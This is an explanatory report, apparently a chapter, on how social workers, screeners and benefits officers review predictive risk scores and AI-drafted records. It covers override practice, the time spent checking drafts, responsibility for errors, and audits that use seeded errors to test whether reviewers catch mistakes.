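Douglas County introduced its own tool through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied the results. Eiermann and colleagues summarise their finding that caseworkers who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Discussions were also a little shorter. The trial could not reliably measure what happened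 to the children later.

The two trials therefore don't contradict each other, because one found signs of less harm and the Douglas County trial could not be used to check for them. Part of the reason is how each trial assigned the score. Douglas County assigned it to teams on particular days, so the same family could have a meeting with the score in March and one without it in June. If half of all meetings had the score, a child with three referrals would have a seven in eight chance of at least one meeting with it. Over time, the two groups of children would become hard to tell apart. The pandemic also disrupted the Douglas County trial.

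The teams may also have used the scores differently. Douglas County's teams opened the score only after their first discussion and rarely changed their minds. In the *Better Together* county, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could still affect what they asked. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, and the counties differed in other ways. An agency could combine the advantages by having each team member write down a view, then opening the score, then starting the discussion.

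### The case for trusting the model

Some researchers would follow the score in most disagreements. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did, including a 2006 review of 56 years of studies. People who see a model's prediction may do better than they would alone, but they often still do worse than the model. If that holds in child protection, overrides make predictions less accurate on average.

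Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who made this research famous in the 1950s, described an exception. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often. A screener may treat a mother's apology or a tidy kitchen as decisive when families with both are common in the data.

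*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.68 for English social workers and an average of 0.75 for a set of English models. The AUC is the chance that a person or model gives a higher risk estimate to a child who later enters care than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 100 such pairs of children, the social workers would rank 68 correctly and the models 75.

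Wilkins and Benett also compared social workers with ChatGPT directly. They took 12 anonymised referrals from one English council and asked what had happened next, for example whether the child came into care or the mother attended an antenatal appointment. The 581 social workers and ChatGPT (version 3.5, now an old model) gave each outcome a probability. The researchers marked the answers with the Brier score:

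BS = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, f is the probability given to each possible outcome, and o is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a social worker gives a child a 70 per cent chance of coming into care and a 30 per cent chance of not. If the child comes into care, she scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the child doesn't, she scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Someone who always says fifty-fifty scores 0.50.

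The social workers averaged 0.49 and ChatGPT 0.42, where a lower score is more accurate. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The social workers' average is close to what fifty-fifty guesses would score on a question with two answers, though some questions had more than two. Individual social workers' scores varied far more, from 0.22 for the most accurate to 1.55 for the least, so an agency that defers to "professional judgement" is relying on very different levels of skill depending on the social worker.

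### Why a better prediction doesn't settle the decision

The figures of 0.68 and 0.75 come from similar but not identical tasks, and Wilkins and Benett say that direct comparisons are lacking. Much of the models' success also came from correctly predicting that rare events would not happen, which is easier than identifying the few children who will experience them. The social workers in the ChatGPT study had only a short written referral and could not ring the school or see the child, so the study tested them without the information they are best placed to gather.

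In the GroupLens study, Allegheny's screeners looked for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a small child left alone. Like Douglas County's teams, they were not trying to predict removal over two years. A family can have a high chance of removal over two years and still give no reason for a visit this week, so a score of 19 and a decision to close the report may both be right.

Even a perfect prediction of harm would not show whether an investigation would help. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, but a social worker already sees the family every week, so a new investigation would lower the risk only to 38 per cent. Another child has a 15 per cent chance, and an investigation would lower it to 5 per cent. Investigating 100 families like the second would protect ten children, compared with two for 100 families like the first. In the county studied in *Better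 Together*, 30 per cent of the children with the top score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

An accurate model is a strong reason to take a surprising score seriously, but not to let the score replace the practitioner's decision. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score reduced harm more, and treated groups more equally, than the score alone would have. They had to estimate this because they could not legally or practically run a trial in which the algorithm decided alone.

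### Settling a disagreement step by step

In an invented case, a neighbour tells the hotline that nine-year-old Callum is often out alone after dark. The screener writes that she would close the report because it is August and many children his age play outside in the evening. However, the report's risk score is 18.

The screener starts by listing the information she has that the model lacks, and anything in the records that she has not considered. The model has no information about the neighbour's call or the time of year. The records contain three earlier reports and show that the agency placed Callum's older sister in foster care five years ago. The screener has seen the placement on the file but has not read why it happened.

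A fact that is already in the records should count only once. Suppose a score means a 14 per cent chance of removal, or odds of 14 to 86. If the caller reports something new that is four times as common in families where a removal follows as in other families, the odds become 56 to 86, a chance of about 39 per cent. But if the caller is describing an incident that the agency recorded last year, the score may already reflect it, and the screener should not raise her estimate of the risk again. She won't calculate this during a call, and the agency will seldom know the right multiplier, but she can ask whether a fact is new.

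Next she looks for the missing fact that could change the decision, which for Callum is the reason for his sister's placement. If the agency removed the sister because a stepfather hit her, and he has since died, the placement has little bearing on Callum's evenings. If the agency removed her because their mother left the children alone overnight, the neighbour may be describing the same problem again. The screener reads the old court report and finds it was the second reason. She then rings the school, where a teacher says that Callum gets himself up in the morning and often arrives late.

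The screener takes the disagreement and her findings to a supervisor. If she presented only her recommendation, the supervisor might approve it without realising that the score and the file conflicted with it. The supervisor asks what the screener has learned since she opened the score, and what they still don't know. In Allegheny, a supervisor who sees gaps in a report can also send a caseworker to make a preliminary check before deciding whether to open a full investigation. This is often the best option when a telephone call can't resolve the disagreement.

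In this case, they then decide to investigate because the new facts support the score. With the stepfather's history and a reassuring account from the school, they could have closed the report despite the score of 18.

When nobody can get the missing fact in time, the supervisor should compare how much harm each mistake would do and how easily the agency could correct it. If a young child may be in danger tonight, an unnecessary visit is usually the lesser harm. If a fraud score suggests that a claimant has hidden income but the officer thinks the payslips are genuine, the officer can keep paying the claimant while checking with the employer, because a few weeks' overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction.

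### Recording the reason for an override

A useful record includes the score and what it predicts, the decision, the information that justified departing from the score, the source of that information, and what remains unknown. It should also name the supervisor who agreed. Allegheny required supervisors to document and review their reasons when they closed a case labelled mandatory.

The practitioner's reason should explain why the decision is right for the child, not only why the score might be wrong. If a screener shows that old records have pushed the score up, she has shown that the score is weak evidence of danger, but she still needs evidence about the child's life now to show that the child is safe.

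The table contrasts notes that merely repeat a first impression with notes that support the decision.

| Score and decision | First impression repeated | Sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18, close | "The score is high because of old history." | "The earlier reports date from 2017, when the mother was using heroin. Her support worker visits weekly and saw both children yesterday, well and properly fed." |
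| 19, close | "We have already looked into this." | "Same allegation as in May. The investigator visited on 12 May and found no neglect. I rang the caller, who has seen nothing new since then." |
| 3, investigate | "The score is too low for this." | "The daughter has missed her psychiatric medication for nine days. Her doctor told me today that stopping suddenly is dangerous." |
| 2, investigate | "I have a bad feeling about this family." | "The family moved here in March, so we hold almost no records. The teacher has seen new bruises on two Mondays." |

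A weak note may accompany a good decision. A feeling about a family sometimes comes from something the practitioner noticed but has not put into words, and the supervisor can help her work out what it was. They can then check it. If they can't identify it, the note should say that the decision rests on an impression.

One Douglas County team closed a neglect referral with a score of 19 partly because the child "eventually made it home from school that day". The team may have been right, but that detail came from the report they had already read, so they were explaining their first view again without testing it. A supervisor can check for this by asking whether the team's reason is based on anything they have checked since seeing the score, and whether they would have raised the same objection to a score they liked.

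A practitioner who gives up her own view to follow the score should also record why. If only overrides need a written explanation, agreeing with the score becomes the quicker choice. "Changed to investigate because the score was 18" is as weak a reason as "closed because the score is unreliable". In Callum's case, the screener would write that the score led her to the court report, and that the report and the teacher's account changed her mind.

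## Giving reviewers time, authority and a fair share of responsibility

The screener in Callum's case changed her mind because she had time to read an old court report, access to the file that held it, and a supervisor who asked what she had found. An equally skilled colleague with 15 reports waiting and no access to court papers might have signed off her own first decision or followed the score.

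A heavy caseload is the most obvious reason a capable reviewer might sign off AI-assisted work without checking it properly. Managers can also cause this by setting targets that assume a tool has already saved time, leaving her open to blame if she departs from a score, or letting a supplier delete the recording she needs.

### When checking uses up the time saved

A social worker who signs off 20 AI-drafted records a month spends 40 minutes checking them if each takes two minutes, and 20 hours if each takes an hour. Social workers in British councils have reported both checking times. For a team of ten, an hour per record adds up to 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

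Whether the tool still saves time depends on how much writing it replaces:

net saving = n × (s − c)

Here n is the number of records, s is the time the tool saves on each one before checking, and c is the time each check takes. Checking uses up the whole saving when c equals s.

Reported time savings vary widely. In the Swindon pilot described earlier, writing up an assessment took two and a half hours less. In Kingston, according to the Local Government Association, the time needed to write up a supervision meeting between a social worker and her manager fell from 40 minutes to less than ten. The software supplier System C claims in *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount* that write-ups that used to take one to two hours now take half as long or less. The table applies the formula to 20 records of each kind, using the two-hour write-ups for System C.

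| Record | Saved on each before checking | Net saving with a 10-minute check | Net saving with an hour's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swindon's assessment notes | 2.5 hours | 46 hours 40 minutes | 30 hours |
| System C's longer write-ups | 1 hour | 16 hours 40 minutes | None |
| Kingston's supervision notes | 30 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | A loss of 10 hours |

The Swindon and Kingston figures don't separate checking from writing, so they may already include some time spent checking. An hour's check would be too long for most supervision notes, but a court report may need the full hour even if the council then saves nothing.

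The same uncertainty affects weekly totals. Somerset Council's reported saving of 11 hours a week comes to about 48 hours a month. If that figure excludes careful checking, 20 hours of checking a month would use up about two-fifths of the saving. In the CELCIS webinar, Bruff recounted that other social workers had told the Ada Lovelace Institute their tool saved two or three minutes here and there. For them, anything beyond a skim would take longer than the time saved.

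### Targets that spend the saving in advance

Some managers are already planning how to use the time AI might save, before anyone knows how much that will be. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in BASW's magazine Professional Social Work, describes one who wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Other managers felt pressure to show a return on what the council had spent. Over 20 working days, a second daily visit would increase the number of records from 20 to 40. If each record took an hour to check, a social worker would spend 40 hours a month checking them, on top of the extra visits and travel.

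Once a council has raised its target, a social worker who checks carefully looks slow, because her manager can count her visits but can't easily see the errors she has removed. One social worker told the researchers that conversations in her team were mostly about how much time the tool had saved, and less about quality.

The council has good reason to use some of the time saved to see more people. Someone waiting months for an assessment may fall or be unable to wash in the meantime, and some social workers said the tools had helped them clear backlogs. But the council first needs to know how much time the tools save once checking is counted. It could hold caseloads steady for several months and record the time staff spend on both writing and checking.

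Dumfries and Galloway Council says its AI scribe saves social workers nine hours a week, and it has promised not to fill that time with extra cases. McLean (2026) reports in *AI tool helping social workers in Dumfries and Galloway manage workloads* that the social workers had been averaging 44.65 hours a week on 36-hour contracts. The time saved would barely cover those 8.65 extra hours, so filling it with new cases would have left staff as overworked as before. Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that the council would repeat its study of how staff use their time after a full year with the tool, which should show whether the saving lasts.

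Research in Practice expects shorter working weeks to absorb much of any net time saving elsewhere too, and reports that some of social workers' time moves from writing to checking. Health services also have little evidence on how staff use the time saved. Most evaluations of AI scribes there report only the minutes saved, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care*.

Reviewers need access to the source as well as time to check it. Dumfries and Galloway tells its supplier to delete transcripts after 90 days at most, and can ask for earlier deletion. This protects privacy and gives staff time to correct a draft, but a complaint or court hearing may come after the transcript has been deleted. A council could keep a recording longer when a serious decision depends on it, and delete the others on schedule.

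The way a draft reaches the file can also affect whether anyone reads it. Morgan said he would refuse to use a scribe that could write directly into the council's case system. Bruff said some councils were considering software that would transfer the text automatically. Someone who has to copy the text manually must at least open the draft, but can still paste it in without reading it.

### Who may override a score

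Two benefits offices might both say that "the officer makes the final decision". In one, the officer can release a flagged payment herself. In the other, she can only recommend its release, and a manager approves it the following week, which may be after the claimant's rent is due.

An agency has to specify who can override an output, whose approval they need and how soon they can get it. If screeners need a supervisor's approval at seven on a Friday evening and supervisors leave at five, the agency must name a deputy or say what happens until Monday.

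It also matters which decisions need approval. In Allegheny, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report labelled "mandatory", but not to follow the label. That made it easier to follow it, even for a screener who believed the family didn't need a visit.

Suppose screeners, left to their own judgement, would close 100 high-scoring reports in a year. Each closure now requires a form and a conversation with a supervisor. If they ask for approval in 60 cases and supervisors agree to 48, the county will investigate 52 families whom the screeners would have left alone. In the 40 cases where screeners didn't ask, nobody has given a reason for the visit beyond the score. The number of overrides has fallen from 100 to 48, which a manager might take as a sign that staff have come to trust the tool.

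Nobody knows how large this effect was in Allegheny. Staff investigated more of the top-scoring referrals once they had the tool, but the score, the label and the approval rule all started at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the extra families they investigated may also have needed a visit. A second opinion before closing a high-scoring report is reasonable in child protection, because a wrong closure can leave a child in danger.

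If a benefits officer needs approval to release a flagged payment but not to stop it, it is easier to leave a household without money than to pay it. A more cautious office could require a manager's approval for every decision to stop a payment, flagged or not. At ten minutes each, 200 such decisions a month would take about 33 hours of managers' time.

In general, whether a decision needs approval should depend on its effect on the person, not on whether it departs from the score. A child protection agency could require a second opinion before closing any report that alleges serious injury, even if the score is 3. If the agency keeps an extra check for high scores, it can also have supervisors review some decisions that followed the score.

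Restricting what a reviewer can do also reduces what she can fairly be held responsible for. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper about people who oversee safety-critical systems, describes how limits on an overseer's choices can prevent harm but also reduce her moral responsibility for the outcome, because they weaken the connection between it and her actions. The paper is not about welfare, but the reasoning applies to a screener whose agency won't let her close a case.

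### Who takes the blame

If a screener closes a report that scored 19 and the child is later hurt, anyone who reads the file will see that she went against the score. If she sends an investigator to a family who didn't need one, the family may suffer, but an inquiry into her decision is unlikely. So following a high score is the safest choice for her. If the score is low and she closes the case, she has some protection because she can point to the score afterwards.

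*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered those accidents. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold someone responsible despite their limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, a network of ethnographers, describes Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

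*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a similar danger for doctors who use AI decision tools and calls the person who is left legally liable a "liability sink". It suggests judging whether blame is unfair by asking whether the person could, in practice, have acted differently and whether she understood the situation well enough.

Suppose two social workers each sign an AI-written draft containing an invented mention of suicidal thoughts. The first had the recording, an hour to check the draft and training in the mistakes AI scribes make, but she spent the hour on something else. She deserves a good part of the blame. The second had 12 drafts to sign by five o'clock, and the supplier had already deleted the recording. She could have refused to sign, but if her manager had told the team to clear the queue that day, most of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

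British social workers assume full responsibility for the AI scribes they use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, but differ greatly in how reliable they think the tools are. CASCAIDr interprets the study as showing that accountability is shifting to exhausted staff without matching support. Professional Social Work reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for a scribe's mistakes, but gives no example of this happening.

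*Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for Social Work England, lists responsibility for decisions made with AI among the unresolved legal concerns. Bruff asked whether responsibility should rest with the social worker, be spread across the care system or extend to the companies that build the underlying models.

Spreading responsibility also carries a risk, because a worker could excuse a careless signature by saying that the tool wrote the text. Many practitioners don't want that excuse. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* quotes one who told researchers evaluating Magic Notes, the scribe used in Swindon, "I take ownership." A fair division has to specify what each party must do. The following table is a proposal, not a statement of the law.

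| Party | Answers for | Does not fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The checks she says she made, her own analysis, and reporting errors she finds | Errors she had no time, source or training to find |
| Employer | Choosing and testing the tool, workloads, training, access to sources, and acting on reported errors | A fault that the supplier knew about and concealed |
| Supplier | Honest claims about accuracy, correcting faults, warning every customer about them, and handling data as agreed | A use it had clearly advised against |

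In the ChatGPT case in Victoria, the privacy regulator found the department at fault, although the worker had chosen to use the tool. In Britain, a council's contract with its supplier is the obvious place to set out the supplier's share of responsibility. Kingston's agreement with Beam, which sells Magic Notes, covers data access, data processing and background checks on Beam's employees. Such a contract could also require the supplier to tell all its customers when one of them discovers a recurring error.

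Employers remain responsible for choosing a tool even when reviewers catch its mistakes. Green argues that oversight policies would make agency leaders and suppliers less accountable even if people could reliably correct the algorithm, because attention would stay on the reviewer. To counter this, an agency could let reviewers mark a record "not fully checked" and say why. The reviewer's manager would then have to find more time, delay the decision or accept the risk under their own name.

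### Training and the loss of skill

Kingston's training covered the features of Magic Notes and gave staff time to practise with it, including role play with colleagues. Beam also offered on-site shadowing. This teaches staff to use the tool, but to check its drafts they also need to know how those drafts go wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends training on hallucinations, bias, language and consent. A trainer could give staff a recording and its draft, ask them to list every difference, and then have them compare their lists.

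Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, and staff may forget much of what they learned before they use the tool. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff but let them choose whether to use its AI scribe, and about 300 now use it regularly. Anyone who starts using it a year after the course will probably need a refresher.

Over time, practitioners who stop writing and analysing may lose the skill they need to check the AI's work. Meers and colleagues point out that writing is part of how social workers form professional judgements. A social worker who has to explain in writing why a mother's account differs from the school's must first notice the difference. If an AI scribe writes the passage, the social worker can approve it without noticing. A newly qualified colleague may never have learned to spot such differences.

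There is little evidence that using AI erodes practitioners' skills. Research in Practice reports that people raised concerns about deskilling and over-reliance, especially for newly qualified staff, but it did not measure either. It also cites a survey in which office workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Lower effort does not necessarily mean lower skill, and someone who puts less effort into formatting may have more left for analysis. In the review by Haider and colleagues, 95 per cent of the peer-reviewed articles came from health disciplines. They consulted only seven social workers, who worried about their autonomy and felt less able to use their professional curiosity alongside AI.

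In some uses of a scribe, the practitioner still does the thinking. Community Care describes a social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis who talks to the tool alone for 20 minutes about what the person said and what she thinks of it. The tool organises her account, she corrects it, and the assessment takes half as long or less. Practitioners did not always write thoughtfully without a scribe, either. Morgan said his case notes became shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time.

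An employer could ask new staff to write one assessment in five without the tool. If they each wrote 20 assessments a month and the tool saved two and a half hours on each, as it did in Swindon, this would take each of them an extra ten hours a month, so the employer might require it only in their first year. To find out whether skills are declining, the employer could give all staff the same recorded interview each year and ask for an unaided assessment. The comparison would be more convincing if some teams had not yet started using a scribe.

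### What carers think of human review

Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. The remaining 1,102 read about Alex, who has mobility problems and is nervous about a care needs assessment. A social worker visits Alex at home for about an hour, and Alex becomes tearful during the conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned each carer to one of the three endings described earlier: the social worker's own notes, an AI summary she reviewed and corrected, or an AI summary she used without checking. The carers then rated how far they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements, with 3 as the midpoint of the scale.

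| Statement about the process | Social worker's notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

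Carers rated the unchecked summary significantly worse than both alternatives on eight of the nine statements. The exception was the statement about collecting only the minimum information, which a check after the recording could hardly affect. The largest effect was on whether the process treated Alex as a person, where the ending carers had read accounted for 11.3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

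The tests found no significant difference between the social worker's notes and the checked summary on six statements. (The article's text gives the number as five but lists six.) The checked summary did slightly better on information and transparency, but these differences could easily be due to chance, although Meers described them as significant in the CELCIS webinar. The notes did significantly better on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information, so a human check did not remove every objection to the AI.

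The sample was not representative of the public. Only 10 per cent of participants had been through a needs assessment themselves, though about half cared for someone who had. The experiment measured how fair a story seemed to participants, so it can't show whether the checked summary would have been accurate.

### The person described as a further check

In written comments, carers who cautiously welcomed the tools often said that the person being assessed should see the summary and be able to correct it. This would help the reviewer as well as the person. Mrs Hughes, in the earlier example, would have seen at once that "supportive carer" left out her sleepless nights.

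Before the conversation, the social worker should tell the person that AI will be used, what the tool will record and write, who will check it and how long the supplier will keep the recording. Dumfries and Galloway lets people at home choose pen and paper instead, and staff can switch the tool off partway through. For meetings in its offices, it informs people but doesn't rely on their consent. Morgan noted that the refusals had come from parents and carers, not children, who may feel less able to say no. Social workers told Bruff's team that a conversation about consent was of little use in a crisis, and that it was hard to know what consent meant for someone who struggled to understand the tool.

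The person being assessed needs to see the record while the social worker can still check it. In North Tyneside and Northumberland, staff tried tablets with AI software on which children and families could speak, write or draw as they made the record together. Staff could send them the result directly, according to Research in Practice. For an ordinary assessment, the council could send a draft within a week, or read it aloud to anyone who can't easily read it, and keep the recording until the person has had time to respond. If the person sees the draft only after 90 days, the recording that could settle a disagreement may no longer exist.

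Finally, she needs a named person to contact and a date for the reply. British data protection law gives people rights, with exceptions, to obtain their records and have inaccurate personal data corrected, but a formal request is a slow way to fix a wrong name. The social worker should correct plain errors, record a disagreement where the facts remain uncertain, and tell anyone who has received the faulty version, such as a funding panel. If the scribe made the error, the social worker should report it to the employer and supplier.

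If a woman has told a social worker that the partner she lives with is violent, a letter containing the draft could put her at risk, so the social worker should ask her privately how she wants to see it. In a child protection case, the council may have to withhold what a child or a neighbour said.

Some people are also less able to object than others. A mother who fears losing her children may accept a false statement to avoid seeming difficult, and a man with dementia may not remember what he said, so the social worker can't treat silence as confirmation. A risk score is even harder to challenge. A parent may be able to show that a record is wrong but can't know how much it raised the score. The agency should correct the record, run the score again and tell the parent whether the new result changes its decision.

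## Testing whether human review catches errors

People who read a draft of their own assessment will catch some mistakes that the social worker missed. But a council can't use their corrections to measure how well its staff review drafts, because many people never reply and others are afraid to object. It has to test its staff's reviewing directly. The figures it already holds, such as how often staff depart from a tool's output or how many drafts they sign, are a poor substitute.

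### Why override rates and signatures mislead

An override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers reject or change. In four hypothetical benefits offices, a tool recommends whether to pay or stop each of 100 claims per office, and officers make the final decisions.

| Office | Tool's wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
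|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

Offices A and B both override 4 per cent of their tool's recommendations, but A has a good tool and careful officers, while B has a bad tool and officers who rarely question it. Offices C and D both override 20 per cent. In C, the officers correct every mistake the tool makes. In D, they keep overriding the tool to stop payments to claimants they distrust, and they make more wrong decisions than if they had followed it every time.

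Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. They may have agreed because the recommendations were good or because they had stopped questioning them. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what officers did when VioGén was wrong.

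Staff may also be afraid to disagree. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, and advisers learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reports that a trainer warned staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Staff rarely corrected the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

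Reviewers who often override an AI system may be serving their employer rather than the person affected. The EDPS describes research by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits office under pressure to save money should therefore check whether most of its overrides change a recommendation to pay into a refusal.

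A signature doesn't show that someone reviewed a decision properly. In a recruitment example from the ICO, a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low score. The manager nominally made both decisions but properly reviewed only the successful candidate.

Reviewers can't reliably judge how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of a problem. People who missed these faults were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt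 more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Neither study involved social workers, but both are reasons not to accept a staff survey as evidence that review works.

Some patterns in a system's logs justify a closer look. A reviewer who approves a 600-word draft in 40 seconds, for example, has not read it all. An auditor can also look for recordings that nobody opened, identical reasons on dozens of overrides, and a rush of approvals just before a deadline. These are signs of nominal review, though they don't prove that any error got through. Their absence also proves little, because a reviewer can listen to an entire recording and still miss a mistake.

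### Turning criteria into things an auditor can observe

Published criteria for good oversight mostly describe the reviewer's position. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if she can change the result (causal power), knows enough about the situation to see what to do (epistemic access), can choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

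Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, in their account, so they put the idea as a formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The EDPS uses a similar list but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. It stresses that staff must be able to do so without fearing the consequences. In 2026, it published the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The table lists what an auditor could look for in a welfare agency, based on these documents.

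| Condition | What an auditor can observe |
|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Whether an officer can reverse an output in a training copy of the system without help, and whether past overrides took effect in time |
| Knowledge of the situation | Whether reviewers can open the recording or file, and what share of known errors they find |
| Self-control | Cases per shift, interruptions by other work, and whether reviewers miss more errors late in the day |
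| Freedom to disagree | What happened to staff after their last few overrides, and whether managers discouraged any |
| Fitting intentions | What targets and appraisals reward, and whether overrides mostly help or mostly harm the people affected |

An auditor can check in an afternoon whether reviewers have the power to override the system. Checking their intentions takes longer, because few people will admit that they care more about their targets than about claimants. Sterz and colleagues suggest role conflicts as one place to look. For example, an officer whose appraisal counts the money she saves has a reason to accept a false fraud flag.

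Paper evidence is weakest at showing whether reviewers know enough to catch errors. A reviewer may have a training certificate, a clear screen and access to the recording, and still not notice that the draft has left out a fall. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. The auditor can only find out how these combine by giving reviewers some errors to find.

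### Seeded errors

Suppose an AI tool drafts 200 summaries a month and 10 per cent of them contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the 20 faulty drafts, they correct 12 and sign the other 8. The number of faulty records left is

N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of drafts, e is the share with a serious error, and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. To leave only two faulty records, the council could raise c to 90 per cent, or keep c at 60 per cent and find a tool with an e of 2.5 per cent.

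These rates are assumptions, but an error rate of 10 per cent is plausible. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used AI scribes, 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. About half the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, so the rate of serious errors was probably lower. But GPs can report only the errors they notice.

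The council can estimate c using seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately put into test material to see whether reviewers find them. An experienced practitioner thoroughly checks and corrects a set of drafts, then adds one mistake to each of half the drafts. Reviewers get the drafts, the sources and their usual amount of time. The auditor counts the mistakes they find and the correct statements they change, because otherwise a reviewer who deleted every doubtful sentence would get full marks.

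The mistakes planted in a test should be plausible and of several kinds, because reviewers can catch some kinds more easily than others. They could include an invented remark, an omission, and a true fact given the wrong meaning, as with the doll in Victoria. If the only mistake were a misspelt name in every draft, the test would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

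The same audit found six omissions. When the doctors wrote their notes without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so the researchers concluded that the missing details were probably not critical to safety. An auditor should decide which omissions matter before the test, or reviewers may fail for leaving out details that competent practitioners would not record.

An agency can also plant a mistake in the conversation that an AI tool records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated medical consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, including eight of the ten that affected the patient's statements. The other repeated 12, including all ten. The study tested only the tools, but a council could ask social workers to check notes produced this way. Few would find a mistranslation without the original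 speech and someone who understood it.

Even if reviewers find all 30 seeded errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they miss each error with probability p, the chance that they find all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5 per cent, they would have to find 59 out of 59, and for 1 per cent, 299 out of 299.

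A middling result is also uncertain. If reviewers find 18 of 30 errors, the best estimate of c is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 41 to 77 per cent. For the council with 20 faulty drafts a month, that means about 5 to 12 faulty records a month, with a best estimate of 8. Results for one person are even less certain. A social worker who finds all three errors in her share of the test could have a true miss rate as high as 63 per cent. The test can measure a team's performance, but it is a poor basis for judging an individual. These calculations also treat all the errors as equally hard to find, although some will be harder than others.

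The test takes a moderate amount of staff time. If ten reviewers each check six drafts, three of which contain a different seeded error, they cover 30 errors. At half an hour per check, this takes 30 hours, and preparing the drafts might take another 30. The council would then need to repeat the test, because Spatola recommends checking whether users can still detect a tool's failures after repeated exposure to it. Reviewers who do well in the first month may check less carefully by the eighth because they have grown used to good drafts.

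An auditor can't use seeded errors to measure how often the tool makes mistakes in ordinary use, because the auditor chose how many to plant. Seeded errors may also differ from the tool's own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that empirical research on oversight is disconnected from practice because it relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Reviewers who suspect a test will probably read more carefully than they do on a busy day, so their test results are likely to be close to the best they can manage.

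Allegheny's faulty scores were an accidental test of this kind in ordinary working conditions, but no agency should deliberately repeat it with real families.

### Keeping seeded errors away from real people

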